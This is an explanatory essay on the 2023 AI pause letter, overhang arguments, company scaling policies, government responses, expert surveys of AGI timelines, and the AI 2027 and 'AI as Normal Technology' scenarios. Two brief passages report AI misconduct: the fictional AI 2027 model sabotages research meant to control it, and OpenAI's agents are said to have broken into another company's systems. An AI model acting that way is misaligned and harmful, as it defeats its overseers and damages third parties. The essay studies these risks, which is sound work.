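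They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and model designs, label synthetic media, and take responsibility for their products' output. They also thought the people most affected should have a say, such as migrants whom governments watch with automated systems and artists whose work companies have copied. In their view, the signatories had treated the race to larger models as inevitable and questioned only its speed.

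Some of this criticism is too sweeping. The critics wrote that the letter addressed none of the present harms, but its signatories asked for watermarks and liability and warned of propaganda and lost jobs. The critics also agreed with the proposal on watermarks. Their stronger point is that a six-month pause would not have changed what companies were already doing. GPT-4 would have stayed on sale, and OpenAI would not have had to reveal what it had trained the model on. A disclosure law would apply to products already in use and would have no end date.

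The critics' complaint and remedy do not depend on when AGI arrives, but their refusal to frame the issue in terms of AGI made it harder to cooperate with people who wanted many of the same rules. The Future of Life Institute replied that present and future harms were "not mutually exclusive challenges" and pointed to its support for the European Union's AI Act. Mitchell thought the choice of emphasis still mattered, and told Reuters that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

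### Critics who thought a pause would do harm

LeCun, then at Meta, and Andrew Ng held a public discussion in April 2023 to explain why they opposed the pause. Ng thought AGI was decades away. LeCun argued that nobody yet had a design for a human-level system, so it was premature to work out how to make one safe. He accepted regulation of products that reach the public but opposed limits on research. Ng argued that better models could improve education and health care. He also thought that only governments could enforce a moratorium, and that they would set a terrible precedent by halting a technology they did not understand.

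Their position depends on when AGI will arrive more than any other position in this dispute does. If AGI is decades away, a pause gives up real benefits to reduce a risk that researchers will have time to study later. But the argument is weaker against signatories such as Vardi, who wanted companies to slow down because of fraud and lost jobs.

Another objection was that a pause would favor OpenAI's competitors. Spinellis, in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, observed that a limit set at the level of GPT-4 would stop mainly OpenAI, while competitors that employed some of the signatories could improve their models up to that level. Musk, who signed the letter, had registered a new AI company, xAI, in the same month. A rival might distrust the request for that reason, although the timing does not show why Musk signed.

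Some people who took catastrophic risk seriously also opposed a pause. In *AI pause will likely backfire*, published that September, the researcher Nora Belrose argued that a pause would force alignment researchers to test their ideas on models no stronger than GPT-4, drive development underground or to countries with weaker rules, and make a later jump in capability more likely. Sam Altman had made a version of the last argument a month before the letter appeared.

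### Altman's case for an early start

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which Altman wrote in February 2023, explained why the company was releasing a series of increasingly strong models. People would get used to each one, discover what went wrong and write rules while the stakes were still fairly low, and OpenAI would learn from deploying them. Altman thought the company's best safety work had come from its most capable models, so capability and safety often had to advance together.

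Altman then sorted the possible futures by whether AGI comes soon or late, and whether the "takeoff" from AGI to far more powerful systems is slow or fast. Many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds". Altman's reason was that an early start would leave less of a "compute overhang", or stock of unused computing power. Developers who build AGI as soon as chips are barely good enough cannot suddenly make it much larger, but if they wait while chips improve, there may already be enough hardware to strengthen the first AGI very quickly. He also thought an early date would make it easier for developers to coordinate, perhaps because fewer of them would be close to AGI.

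On this argument a short timeline is good news, though most people treat it as a reason to slow down. Altman still expected that developers would need to slow down together "at critical junctures", and that outsiders might one day have to review training runs before they began. He disagreed with the signatories about whether that moment had come. In April he said that the letter lacked most of the technical detail about where a pause was needed, and that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time.

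A commenter on *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and beyond*, a forum copy of Altman's post, accepted that short timelines might help coordination, but only if developers make good use of them. The commenter thought that OpenAI had both shortened timelines and worsened the race by releasing ChatGPT. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compares the company to an oil firm that promises to act responsibly on climate later while still drilling. Such a firm might be sincere but keep waiting for a final proof of danger that never comes.

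Altman's later plans also conflicted with his argument. In early 2024 newspapers reported that he was seeking possibly trillions of dollars to build more chip factories. Lovely pointed out in *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* that, by Altman's own account, more computing power would make the transition to AGI more dangerous. Someone who wants to start that transition early because chips are scarce has little reason to make them plentiful. The inconsistency is evidence about Altman's motives, but the overhang argument could still be correct.

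### Would computing power pile up?

A pause can produce a sudden jump only if chips keep improving during the pause, the restriction ends abruptly, and developers can use the extra computing power at once.

The size of the jump depends on the assumptions. In the discussion of *Against Argument from Overhang Risk*, a forum post, one commenter imagines a three-year pause during which chipmakers release three generations of chips, each four times as good as the last. A billion dollars would then buy 64 times as much computing power. Cotra's price trend gives a factor of only 2.3 over three years, but if the efficiency of algorithms also kept tripling each year, the combined factor would be about 62. By the same calculation, the six-month pause requested in the letter would only double effective computing power. Overhang is therefore a much more serious objection to a long pause than to the one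 the signatories requested, and it depends heavily on whether research into algorithms continues.

A ban on large training runs would probably slow research on better algorithms. In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, Zach Stein-Perlman notes that some of these algorithms become useful only at larger scales. Developers also learn from each step, so a company that skipped several sizes of model would probably use its new chips less well than one that had trained all of them. In one simple case he describes, a paused company catches up with where it would have been, and in another it resumes at its old rate and stays behind for good. He expects the real outcome to fall between these cases but doesn't claim to know where. He advises planning for the end of a limit from the start, for example by raising it gradually or replacing it with safety audits.

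In *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, Jeffrey Heninger, also of AI Impacts, searched several hundred graphs of technical progress for cases in which something external halted a technology, its main input kept improving, and growth then caught up. He found no good example. The closest was the land speed record, which hardly moved between 1939 and 1963 because of the Second World War and its aftermath. Meanwhile, engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Once drivers could get them, the record rose very fast for two years, though not quite back to the old trend.

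Heninger suggests some reasons why such cases are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. After scientists paused some genetic experiments in 1974, for instance, the guidelines that followed were stricter than the rules before the pause. Investors and skilled people leave a field that might be banned again. A pause in AI would also reduce demand for the chips, so the chips would improve more slowly.

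These reasons make a sudden jump less likely, but if temporary bans tend to become permanent, as the first suggests, Ng had good grounds to worry about the precedent. The historical record is also a limited guide, because few technologies depend on a single input the way AI depends on computing power.

### One sentence about extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy had helped fund, published a one-sentence statement that called reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed it. None of them had signed the pause letter, although three of Hassabis's researchers are listed among its prominent signatories.

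The statement was much easier for a company to support because it contained no date, limit or demand. A person could sign it and keep training larger models. The pause proposed in the letter would have interrupted the main business of the three men's companies, starting with OpenAI's. The men may also have believed the argument for building first, that a careful laboratory would lose its lead to a careless one if it stopped alone. That argument is weaker against the letter than against a unilateral pause, because the letter asked every developer to stop together. To reject the letter on these grounds, they had to think that a joint pause would fail or that this was the wrong time for one.

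Critics suspected that the laboratories were advertising, since talk of extinction makes a product sound powerful and may encourage rules that new competitors cannot afford to follow. Two weeks earlier, Altman had told the US Senate that a government agency should license the most capable models. But he had described superhuman AI as probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival in early 2015, before OpenAI existed, so he did not invent the fear to sell ChatGPT. Someone can sincerely believe in the danger and still prefer the remedies that burden their own company least.

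Of the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award, Bengio signed both the pause letter and the statement on extinction, Hinton signed only the statement, and LeCun signed neither. LeCun's refusal fits his view that the danger was distant. Bengio and Hinton had moved to much the same timeline and both feared extinction, but they disagreed about whether a pause could work. Hinton, who had just left Google so that he could speak freely, said he had not signed the pause letter because researchers in China would continue if Americans stopped.

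### From "pause now" to "pause if"

Over the following months, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to pause development under certain conditions. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, which sorted models by how dangerous they were and set out the security and safety measures required at each level. If a model's abilities got ahead of those measures, Anthropic would pause training until the measures caught up. It withdrew this promise in 2026. OpenAI followed in December 2023 with a draft Preparedness Framework, under which it would score models for several kinds of risk. It would not release a model that still scored "high" after safeguards, and it would stop developing one that still scored "critical".

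The letter's signatories wanted developers to stop until they could show that a stronger system was safe, whereas under these policies developers would continue until their own tests showed that it was dangerous. People with very different timelines could accept this approach because it didn't require them to forecast when AGI would come.

In the discussion of *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*, a commenter complains that such rules tell a company to pause only once it notices it has already crossed the line. Anthropic tried to address this by testing during training, each time a model's effective computing power had grown fourfold, and by setting its warning signs some way below the dangerous level. This helps only if the tests detect the dangerous ability. The companies also wrote the rules, ran the tests and could change either, and no outside body could make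 them stop.

### What governments did, and what continued

Italy was the only government to stop a leading chatbot in the spring of 2023, and it did so over privacy. On March 31 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks, until it had given users more information and control. The authority used an existing law and did not have to take a view on AGI. Its order was closer to what Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors on "Stochastic Parrots" wanted than to what the open letter proposed, but it did not restrict the training of new models.

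In the United States, seven companies promised the White House in July that they would test new models before release and develop watermarks. President Biden went further in October with an order that required developers to tell the government about any training run above 10^26 operations, about five times what outsiders estimated GPT-4 had used. The threshold resembled the limit on computation that the Future of Life Institute had suggested, but the order let companies exceed it as long as they reported their work.

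Britain held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether by accident or on purpose. They agreed to study the risks together, but the declaration set no limit on training. They also asked Bengio to lead an international scientific report. Britain set up a public institute to test models, the United States announced its own, and several companies agreed to let governments test new systems before release. The declaration covered bias and privacy as well as loss of control, so governments that feared different harms and expected AGI at different times could all sign it.

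No leading developer announced the pause the letter requested. Google said in May that it was already training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4, and released the first version in December. Anthropic and Meta released new models in July. OpenAI may have gone several months without training a successor to GPT-4, but outsiders could not verify this, and any such gap was on the company's own schedule. By November Altman was telling reporters that OpenAI had begun work on GPT-5. Musk attended the Bletchley summit, and within days his company xAI had announced its first model, Grok.

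## What each group answers when asked the same questions, 2023 to 2026

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers for the third time in October 2023, about six months after the pause letter, and for the fourth time in December 2024. It asked almost the same questions both times, so readers can check whether researchers who come to expect AGI sooner also start to want slower progress. Other surveys from these years compare safety researchers with other academics, or include a few employees of the leading laboratories. Donors hardly appear in any of these surveys.

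### Earlier dates, the same divided wishes

The 2023 results come from Grace and colleagues. AI Impacts published the 2024 results only in September 2026, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the main ones. The last four rows of the table show what speed of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic.

| | October 2023 | December 2024 |
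|---|---|---|
| Answered | 2,778 (15%) | 2,052 (10%), of whom 1,580 counted |
| 50% date for HLMI | 2047 | 2042 |
| 50% date for full automation of labour | 2116 | 2098 |
| Median chance of human extinction or a similar loss of power | 5% | 10% |
| Prefer faster progress | 38% | 34% |
| Prefer the current speed | 27% | 29% |
| Prefer slower progress | 35% | 34% |
| Prefer *much* slower progress (included in the row above) | 5% | 9% |

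In 14 months, researchers' forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved five years earlier and their median estimate of the risk doubled, but the share who wanted slower progress did not grow. Nearly twice as many chose "much slower", though they were still under a tenth of the sample.

Five years may be too small a change to matter. If someone thinks safeguards need three more years of work and their median estimate for AGI moves from 24 years away to 18, the formula in the earlier worked example shows the risk removed by a two-year pause rising from five and a half percentage points to about seven. That difference is unlikely to turn many opponents of a slowdown into supporters.

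The doubled risk estimate partly reflects respondents' preference for round numbers, so it matters less than it might appear to. AI Impacts asked about extinction in three slightly different ways, and across all three, 51% of respondents in 2024 gave a chance of at least 10%. If two or three in every hundred had answered 5% instead, the median would have been below 10%. The average was much higher, at 18%, because about a quarter of respondents gave a chance of 25% or more.

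Researchers agreed far more about safety research, which 72% wanted more of. Only 34% wanted slower progress, so if similar people answered both questions, at least 38% wanted more safety research without wanting AI to slow down. Respondents to the fourth survey answered 21 months before the results were published, so their answers cannot reflect the events of 2026.

### How much the wording matters

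The 56-year gap between HLMI and full automation of labour is hard to explain as a considered view of the future, and AI Impacts does not know why it is so large. It lets people who quote the survey choose between a date within most readers' working lives and one near the end of the century. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* treats the questions about the two milestones as two ways of asking the same thing and pools the answers. This gives a 20% chance that machines could do all tasks or occupations by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103. The pooled range is a fairer summary of what the respondents said than a single year.

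The instructions also narrow what the dates mean. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked respondents to leave aside work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to assume that science continues without major disruption. A long pause would be such a disruption, so the survey's dates are forecasts of what happens if nobody stops AI development. A respondent who thinks that governments will halt it in 2030 could still answer 2042. Forecasters on Metaculus have to allow for a halt, because their question is about when AGI will actually appear.

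### Who answers, and what worries them

Most of the people AI Impacts invited did not reply, and those who already worry about AI may have been more willing to. AI Impacts' *FAQ* accepts that safety researchers probably answer more often than their colleagues, but argues that there are too few of them to affect the results much. The 2023 invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts offered payment to attract people without a special interest in it. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% finished the survey. Only about 10% said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among people who had barely thought about the subject, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or something comparable was 5%, the same as for the whole sample.

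The survey's known biases probably make its dates too late. People who took their first degree in Asia expect HLMI earlier than others, and they replied at only 84% of the average rate. Staff at the frontier laboratories are probably also under-represented, as Portfolio notes, because AI Impacts finds its respondents through academic publications and these companies publish less than they used to. If laboratory staff expect AGI sooner than academics and fewer of them enter the sample each time, opinion across the whole field has moved by more than the five years in the table.

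Some respondents object to the questions themselves. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen or what the AI could do, and that this vagueness draws attention away from more urgent problems. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied that it matters whether most AI researchers think the risk is real, and that at least one survey should ask. Van Erven's complaint is a good reason to distrust the exact percentages, but a weaker reason to doubt Grace's more modest conclusion that researchers as a group do not consider the danger negligible.

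Researchers at University College London got a very different result when they asked more than 4,000 people to name their own main concern. Only 3% named existential risk, according to Portfolio. AI Impacts criticises the survey because only 4% of those invited answered and the team excluded about a fifth of the completed questionnaires. But the two results could both be accurate, because a person can give extinction a one-in-ten chance when asked directly and still think first of fraud or biased software when asked what is wrong with AI. Respondents to the fourth AI Impacts survey ranked their worries similarly when given a list, with 83% reporting substantial or extreme concern about AI spreading false information and 46% about a powerful AI with badly set goals. Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru could cite those figures in support of concentrating on present harms, although respondents did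 not have to choose one kind of harm over the other.

### Safety researchers compared with other academics

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports safety researchers' views separately, while AI Impacts, which surveys authors across the field, does not. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 (about 10%) replied. They rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The survey defines AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

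| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
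| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Academics and industry respondents mostly agree with each other on these statements, while the safety researchers differ from both on most of them. But the safety group is only 9% of the sample, or ten people at most, and its averages are all multiples of one seventh, so they probably come from seven people. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship programme where Field did the study. By a rough calculation, the gap between them and the academics on the first statement is about two and a half times the error expected from chance, so it probably holds among people like those he surveyed. The gap between academics and industry respondents is smaller than the expected error.

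"Industry" here means about 14 engineers and researchers at any company that uses machine learning, not specifically at frontier laboratories. They were slightly more doubtful than the academics that existing methods could produce AGI. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic express the opposite view in public, but a company that uses AI for a task such as detecting faulty parts has little reason to share their expectations.

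Field also asked when people should build AGI. The choices were never, "eventually, but not soon", soon but not as fast as possible, and as fast as possible. Most safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon", so they favoured delay without rejecting the goal. Industry respondents were more divided, and about 36% (five people or so) favoured rapid development. None of the groups reached much agreement.

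Respondents who wanted AGI soon tended to think that the risks were overstated and that people could switch off a misbehaving system. Those who wanted nobody ever to build it strongly disagreed that people could switch it off. Wanting delay is therefore linked to fearing AGI at least as clearly as to expecting it early. The sample is too small to separate the two, because the safety researchers thought AGI was both closer and more dangerous. The first statement in the table also mixes them, since a person can reject "too far away to be worth worrying about" either because they think AGI is near or because they think even a distant catastrophe deserves attention.

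Field suspects that much scepticism about AI risk comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. Among people who knew about scalable oversight (ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. This is suggestive, but people who are already worried have more reason to read safety research. Other links are weak. The correlation between knowing another safety concept and disagreeing that risks are overstated was 0.23, which explains only about 5% of the variation in answers. Field also gave respondents short texts at random, including a warning by Stuart Russell and a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Their views hardly changed, though a few pages teach far less than an education in the subject would.

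### A standing panel of experts

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, began regularly surveying a fixed group in 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) lists the experts as 76 computer scientists, 76 people who work in industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. The institute also surveys superforecasters and members of the public. The panel provides the best available comparison between professions because everyone answers the same detailed questions at the same time.

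Forecasts differ little between professions, even between computer scientists and economists, and on most questions every profession expects much less than the heads of the AI laboratories have predicted. Individual experts do disagree. In one 2025 question that Sarma and colleagues cite, a quarter of the experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30% or less.

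It is possible to measure how much of the uncertainty in a panel's forecast comes from such disagreement. If every expert gives a range of outcomes and one adds all the ranges together, then

total variance = average variance within each expert's forecast + variance between the experts' central forecasts.

About half the variation in this panel's forecasts comes from disagreement between experts. The rest comes from each expert's own uncertainty, and would remain even if they all agreed on a central forecast.

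Only 20 of the industry members, or 6% of all the experts, work at the five leading AI companies. That is too few to move the panel's median much, even if all 20 expect AGI by 2028. Industry's agreement with the other professions is therefore weak evidence of what people at OpenAI or Anthropic think.

In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters when AGI would arrive. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a demanding definition. The system must be on sale and, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks that have economic value. Running it may cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens,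 the median expert's date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, and their date was 2047.

Readers can easily mistake 2050 for the year by which experts think AGI more likely than not, but the condition pushes that year later. Half of 80% is 40%, so the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%. It reaches 50% around 2057, if one draws a straight line between the dates the experts gave. (Multiplying two medians in this way is only approximate.)

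On average, the experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would be at least as important as agriculture, a "technology of the millennium" on the scale they used. Their forecasts put the chance of AGI by 2039 at only about 20%. Participants in the 2022 tournament had thought AGI likelier than an economic explosion, but many of these experts evidently think AI could transform society before it meets the institute's definition of AGI. Someone who thinks this has a reason to want rules early even if they don't expect AGI until the 2050s.

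The experts have been too cautious about at least one near-term measure. They predicted the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, as METR measures it. The record was then 1.5 hours, and their median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's model Mythos. This is a reason to suspect that the panel's dates will move earlier, as AI Impacts' have done, though one such result does not discredit a forecast for 2050.

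Another of the panel's questions described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked what share of the panel would eventually pick each scenario as the closest match to events. Critics objected that the slow scenario already assumed a good deal of progress, which left no option for people who expected AI to stall. Those people could still assign 100% to "slow", since the question asked only for the closest match. But the choices may have influenced anyone who was unsure, by making steady progress look like the least that could happen. The answers are also easy to misread. Someone who says that 25% of the panel will pick "rapid" may think rapid progress has a one-in-four chance and everyone will recognise it, or may be certain that progress will be ambiguous and the panel will split.

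### Can existing methods get there?

The groups may predict different dates for AGI partly because they disagree about current methods. In 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. It found that 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, and 70% opposed halting research aimed at AGI until full safety and control mechanisms exist. Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng similarly thought in 2023 that the danger was distant and a pause premature.

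But people who doubt current methods do not always give a late date for AGI. In October 2026 the website Cybernews polled 103 researchers, defining AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's Romanian report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* gives the results. Of those who answered, 22% thought AGI already existed and another 44% expected it within five years, a total of 66%. Yet 52% said it needed a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% must have been in both groups. Some of them presumably expect the breakthrough soon. Any who said that AGI already exists but still needs a breakthrough probably gave the questions little thought.

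Almost 40% of the 103 respondents to the Cybernews poll wanted developers to slow down work on the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), apparently describing the same poll, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping. That is well above the 34% who preferred slower progress in AI Impacts' 2024 survey. Opinion may have shifted, particularly after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026. However, a media poll this small is weak evidence for a change of that size, and AI Impacts asked about AI progress in general, while Cybernews asked only about the most advanced systems.

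### Company dates beside the others

The table puts the survey results next to dates from company leaders and forecasting groups. OpenAI's entry is a target, and Dario Amodei's is the earliest year he thought plausible, so neither is a median.

| Who, and when | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts respondents, December 2024 | HLMI: machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2042 |
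| AI Impacts respondents, December 2024 | Machines could do every occupation | 50% by 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | AI on sale that beats top professionals in all non-physical occupations | 2050, if it comes before 2100 (80%) |
| The institute's superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 2047, on the same condition |
| Metaculus, February 2026 | AGI, including some robotic skills | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 |
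| Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, April 2026 | An automated coder that a company would keep in preference to all its human programmers | 50% by mid-2028 |
| OpenAI, 2026 | An automated AI researcher | Target of March 2028 |
| Sam Altman, 2025 | AGI | Probably by January 2029, the end of Trump's second term |
| Dario Amodei, 2024 | "Powerful AI", smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields | As early as 2026 |

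The AI Futures Project has probably moved its dates again since April. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November update by the group titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

### Why company leaders give earlier dates

Some of the difference comes from definitions. An automated coder needs no body or knowledge of medicine or law, so it could exist long before machines can do every task. In surveys by Cybernews and the Forecasting Research Institute less than six months apart, 22% of one sample said AGI already existed, while the median expert in the other put it decades away. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, hinted that the company's new model Astra might open the AGI era, according to Insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article. A company can claim AGI by a loose definition while most experts, using a strict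 one, think it has not arrived.

Definitions cannot explain all of the difference, though. HLMI is harder to reach than the institute's AGI in two ways, because it covers physical work and must be cheaper than people, yet AI Impacts' respondents gave it a date eight years earlier. The institute does add two conditions, that the system be on sale and that most of the panel agree it qualifies. But different samples and ways of asking probably matter at least as much as the definitions.

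AGI research attracted early believers, and the same selection continues inside the companies. A researcher who comes to think AGI is 50 years away may well leave for other work, while one who thinks it is close has a strong reason to stay or join a rival.

The need to raise money gives leaders another reason to name an early date. Managers also set ambitious targets, such as OpenAI's, partly to make staff work toward them. Mary Phuong, a researcher at Google DeepMind, advises people to be suspicious of what she says because a laboratory pays her. But these incentives cannot explain why independent forecasters, such as those on Metaculus, also expect AGI in the early 2030s.

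Leaders may also know more, since they see new models first and know which experiments have worked. Anthropic, for example, could test Mythos before METR published the model's score, which nearly reached the panel's forecast for the whole year. But such knowledge usually puts leaders only months ahead. To justify a date 20 years earlier than the panel's, a company would need information that changes the whole forecast, such as strong evidence that AI can take over AI research.

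Views about that possibility probably separate the two sides more than anything else. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which researchers described much the same path. On that path, AI first speeds up programming while people check its work, then handles parts of a research project under human direction, and finally carries out whole cycles of research. All but two were willing to discuss an "intelligence explosion" as the natural consequence, but they differed greatly over when it would happen and how fast.

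An example with invented numbers shows how much the speed of research matters. Suppose two people agree that an automated coder will exist in 2028, and that AGI by the institute's definition would then take another 20 years at the present pace of research. If the first person thinks AI will make research ten times faster, those 20 years become two and AGI arrives in 2030. If the second expects research to go only one and a half times faster, because experiments still need chips and people still have to check the results, AGI arrives in 2041. Their forecasts would differ by 11 years even if they had looked at the same models and coding tests.

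Each would also want a different policy. The first expects two years between a visible warning and AGI, which is hardly enough time to negotiate a treaty, so any agreement has to exist before the warning. The second expects 13 years and can reasonably wait to see what automated coders do.

### The missing surveys

There seems to be no large public survey of staff at the frontier laboratories. The Forecasting Research Institute's 20 panel members are too few to substitute for one, and most of what outsiders know comes from chief executives and employees who choose to speak. In autumn 2026 the non-profit Palisade Research published interviews with 12 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Palisade admits that the interviewees are not representative, because it found them through its own contacts and many work on safety.

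Donors' views are even less well documented. No comparable survey has asked foundations or wealthy individuals when they expect AGI and whether they want it, so the evidence is limited to the published views of a few grant-makers and advisers, such as Holden Karnofsky and Ajeya Cotra. Those views may not be typical, since foundations concerned with present harms have no need to publish a date for AGI.

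Interviews can reveal reasons that a survey would miss. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on the Palisade series, reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of human extinction at 10% or more and calls that absurdly high. He stays because he believes his work directly reduces the risk, and says he would otherwise leave. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight.

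## Two accounts of the coming decade and the policies drawn from them, 2024 to 2025

Surveys collect predicted dates for AGI but seldom the reasoning behind them. In April 2025, two groups published their full reasoning within two weeks of each other. The AI Futures Project expected AI to take over AI research and become superintelligent within a few years. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton expected AI to transform the economy over several decades. Their subsequent public arguments with each other make it easier to see which assumptions lead to which policies.

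### AI that speeds up AI research

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tell a month-by-month story about OpenBrain, an invented American company. They drew on trends in computing and test scores, about 25 war games, and comments from more than 100 people. They thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

OpenBrain builds its models mainly to help with AI research, so each model helps produce the next. The last column of the table shows how much faster the company finds better training methods than it would without AI.

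| Date in the scenario | What OpenBrain's AI can do | Speed of research on methods |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Assist programmers and researchers | 1.5 times normal |
| January 2027 | Nearly match the top experts at building and running experiments | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Do any coding in AI research better and more cheaply than people | 4 times |
| June 2027 | Do most of the research, with some human judgement | 10 times |
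| September 2027 | Outdo every human AI researcher | 50 times |

In the story, superintelligence follows in December 2027. Better methods account for about half of AI progress, and growth in computing power accounts for the rest. AI does not speed up the growth in computing power in the story, so if research on methods runs m times as fast, overall progress runs about (m + 1)/2 times as fast. In June 2027, overall progress is a little over five times as fast.

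Kokotajlo and his co-authors already allow for bottlenecks in AI 2027. In March 2027 of their scenario, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working 30 times as fast as a person. Yet its research only quadruples in speed, because experiments still need chips and extra code brings diminishing returns. A critic who points to bottlenecks therefore has to argue that they would slow research much more than the scenario assumes.

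OpenBrain's rivals are three to nine months behind. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal one of its models, and by autumn China's leading company is only two months behind. OpenBrain's safety team then finds signs that the newest model is sabotaging research meant to keep it under control. The evidence is circumstantial, and executives fear that a pause would hand the lead to China. The story splits into two endings, one in which the company races on and one in which it slows down. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a later interview with Kokotajlo, describe the outcomes as human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

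Kokotajlo and his co-authors preferred slowing down to racing, but they did not offer the slowdown ending as a plan. In July 2026 they published a plan, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, in which the American and Chinese governments postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that companies in several countries would move forward slowly under a "verified slowdown" and disclose everything except the numbers that make up their models.

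The plan follows from two features of the earlier story. Most of the dangerous progress happens within a year and inside one company, so outsiders learn about it too late to write rules. The leading company is also only months ahead, so if it slows down alone, a rival soon overtakes it.

### Why the effects might take decades

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they do not mean unimportant, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too. They divide what others call AI progress into four steps:

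- Invention produces new methods, such as large language models.
- Innovation turns the methods into products.
- Adoption is the decision of a person or firm to use a product.
- Diffusion is the spread of that use through society, which may require new laws and new ways of organising work.

Each step takes time. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier examined about 50 uses of software that informs decisions about people by predicting, for example, who might commit a crime. Most still relied on statistical techniques that were decades old, partly because errors in complex models are hard to find. One hospital tool for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. It had learned to use antibiotic prescriptions as a sign of sepsis, which is of little help when the doctor has yet to notice the infection.

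People also need time to change how they work. In August 2024 about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours involved its use. Electric power took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity figures after Edison opened his first central generating station, because factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines.

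The outside world limits how fast AI can learn, as well as how fast people adopt it. A program can teach itself chess in hours by playing millions of games against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because a crash on a real road can kill someone. Firms also keep much of their knowledge in employees' heads, and learning more about medicine or economic policy often requires experiments on people.

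Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from this that benefits and harms will come mostly from the use of AI, so even very fast progress inside a laboratory would not matter directly. They expect people to stay in control through audits, monitoring and automatic shut-offs, as they do with other machines. Narayanan's World Bank slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, summarize the policy advice as "Improve resilience, promote diffusion." He would therefore like ordinary use of AI to spread faster.

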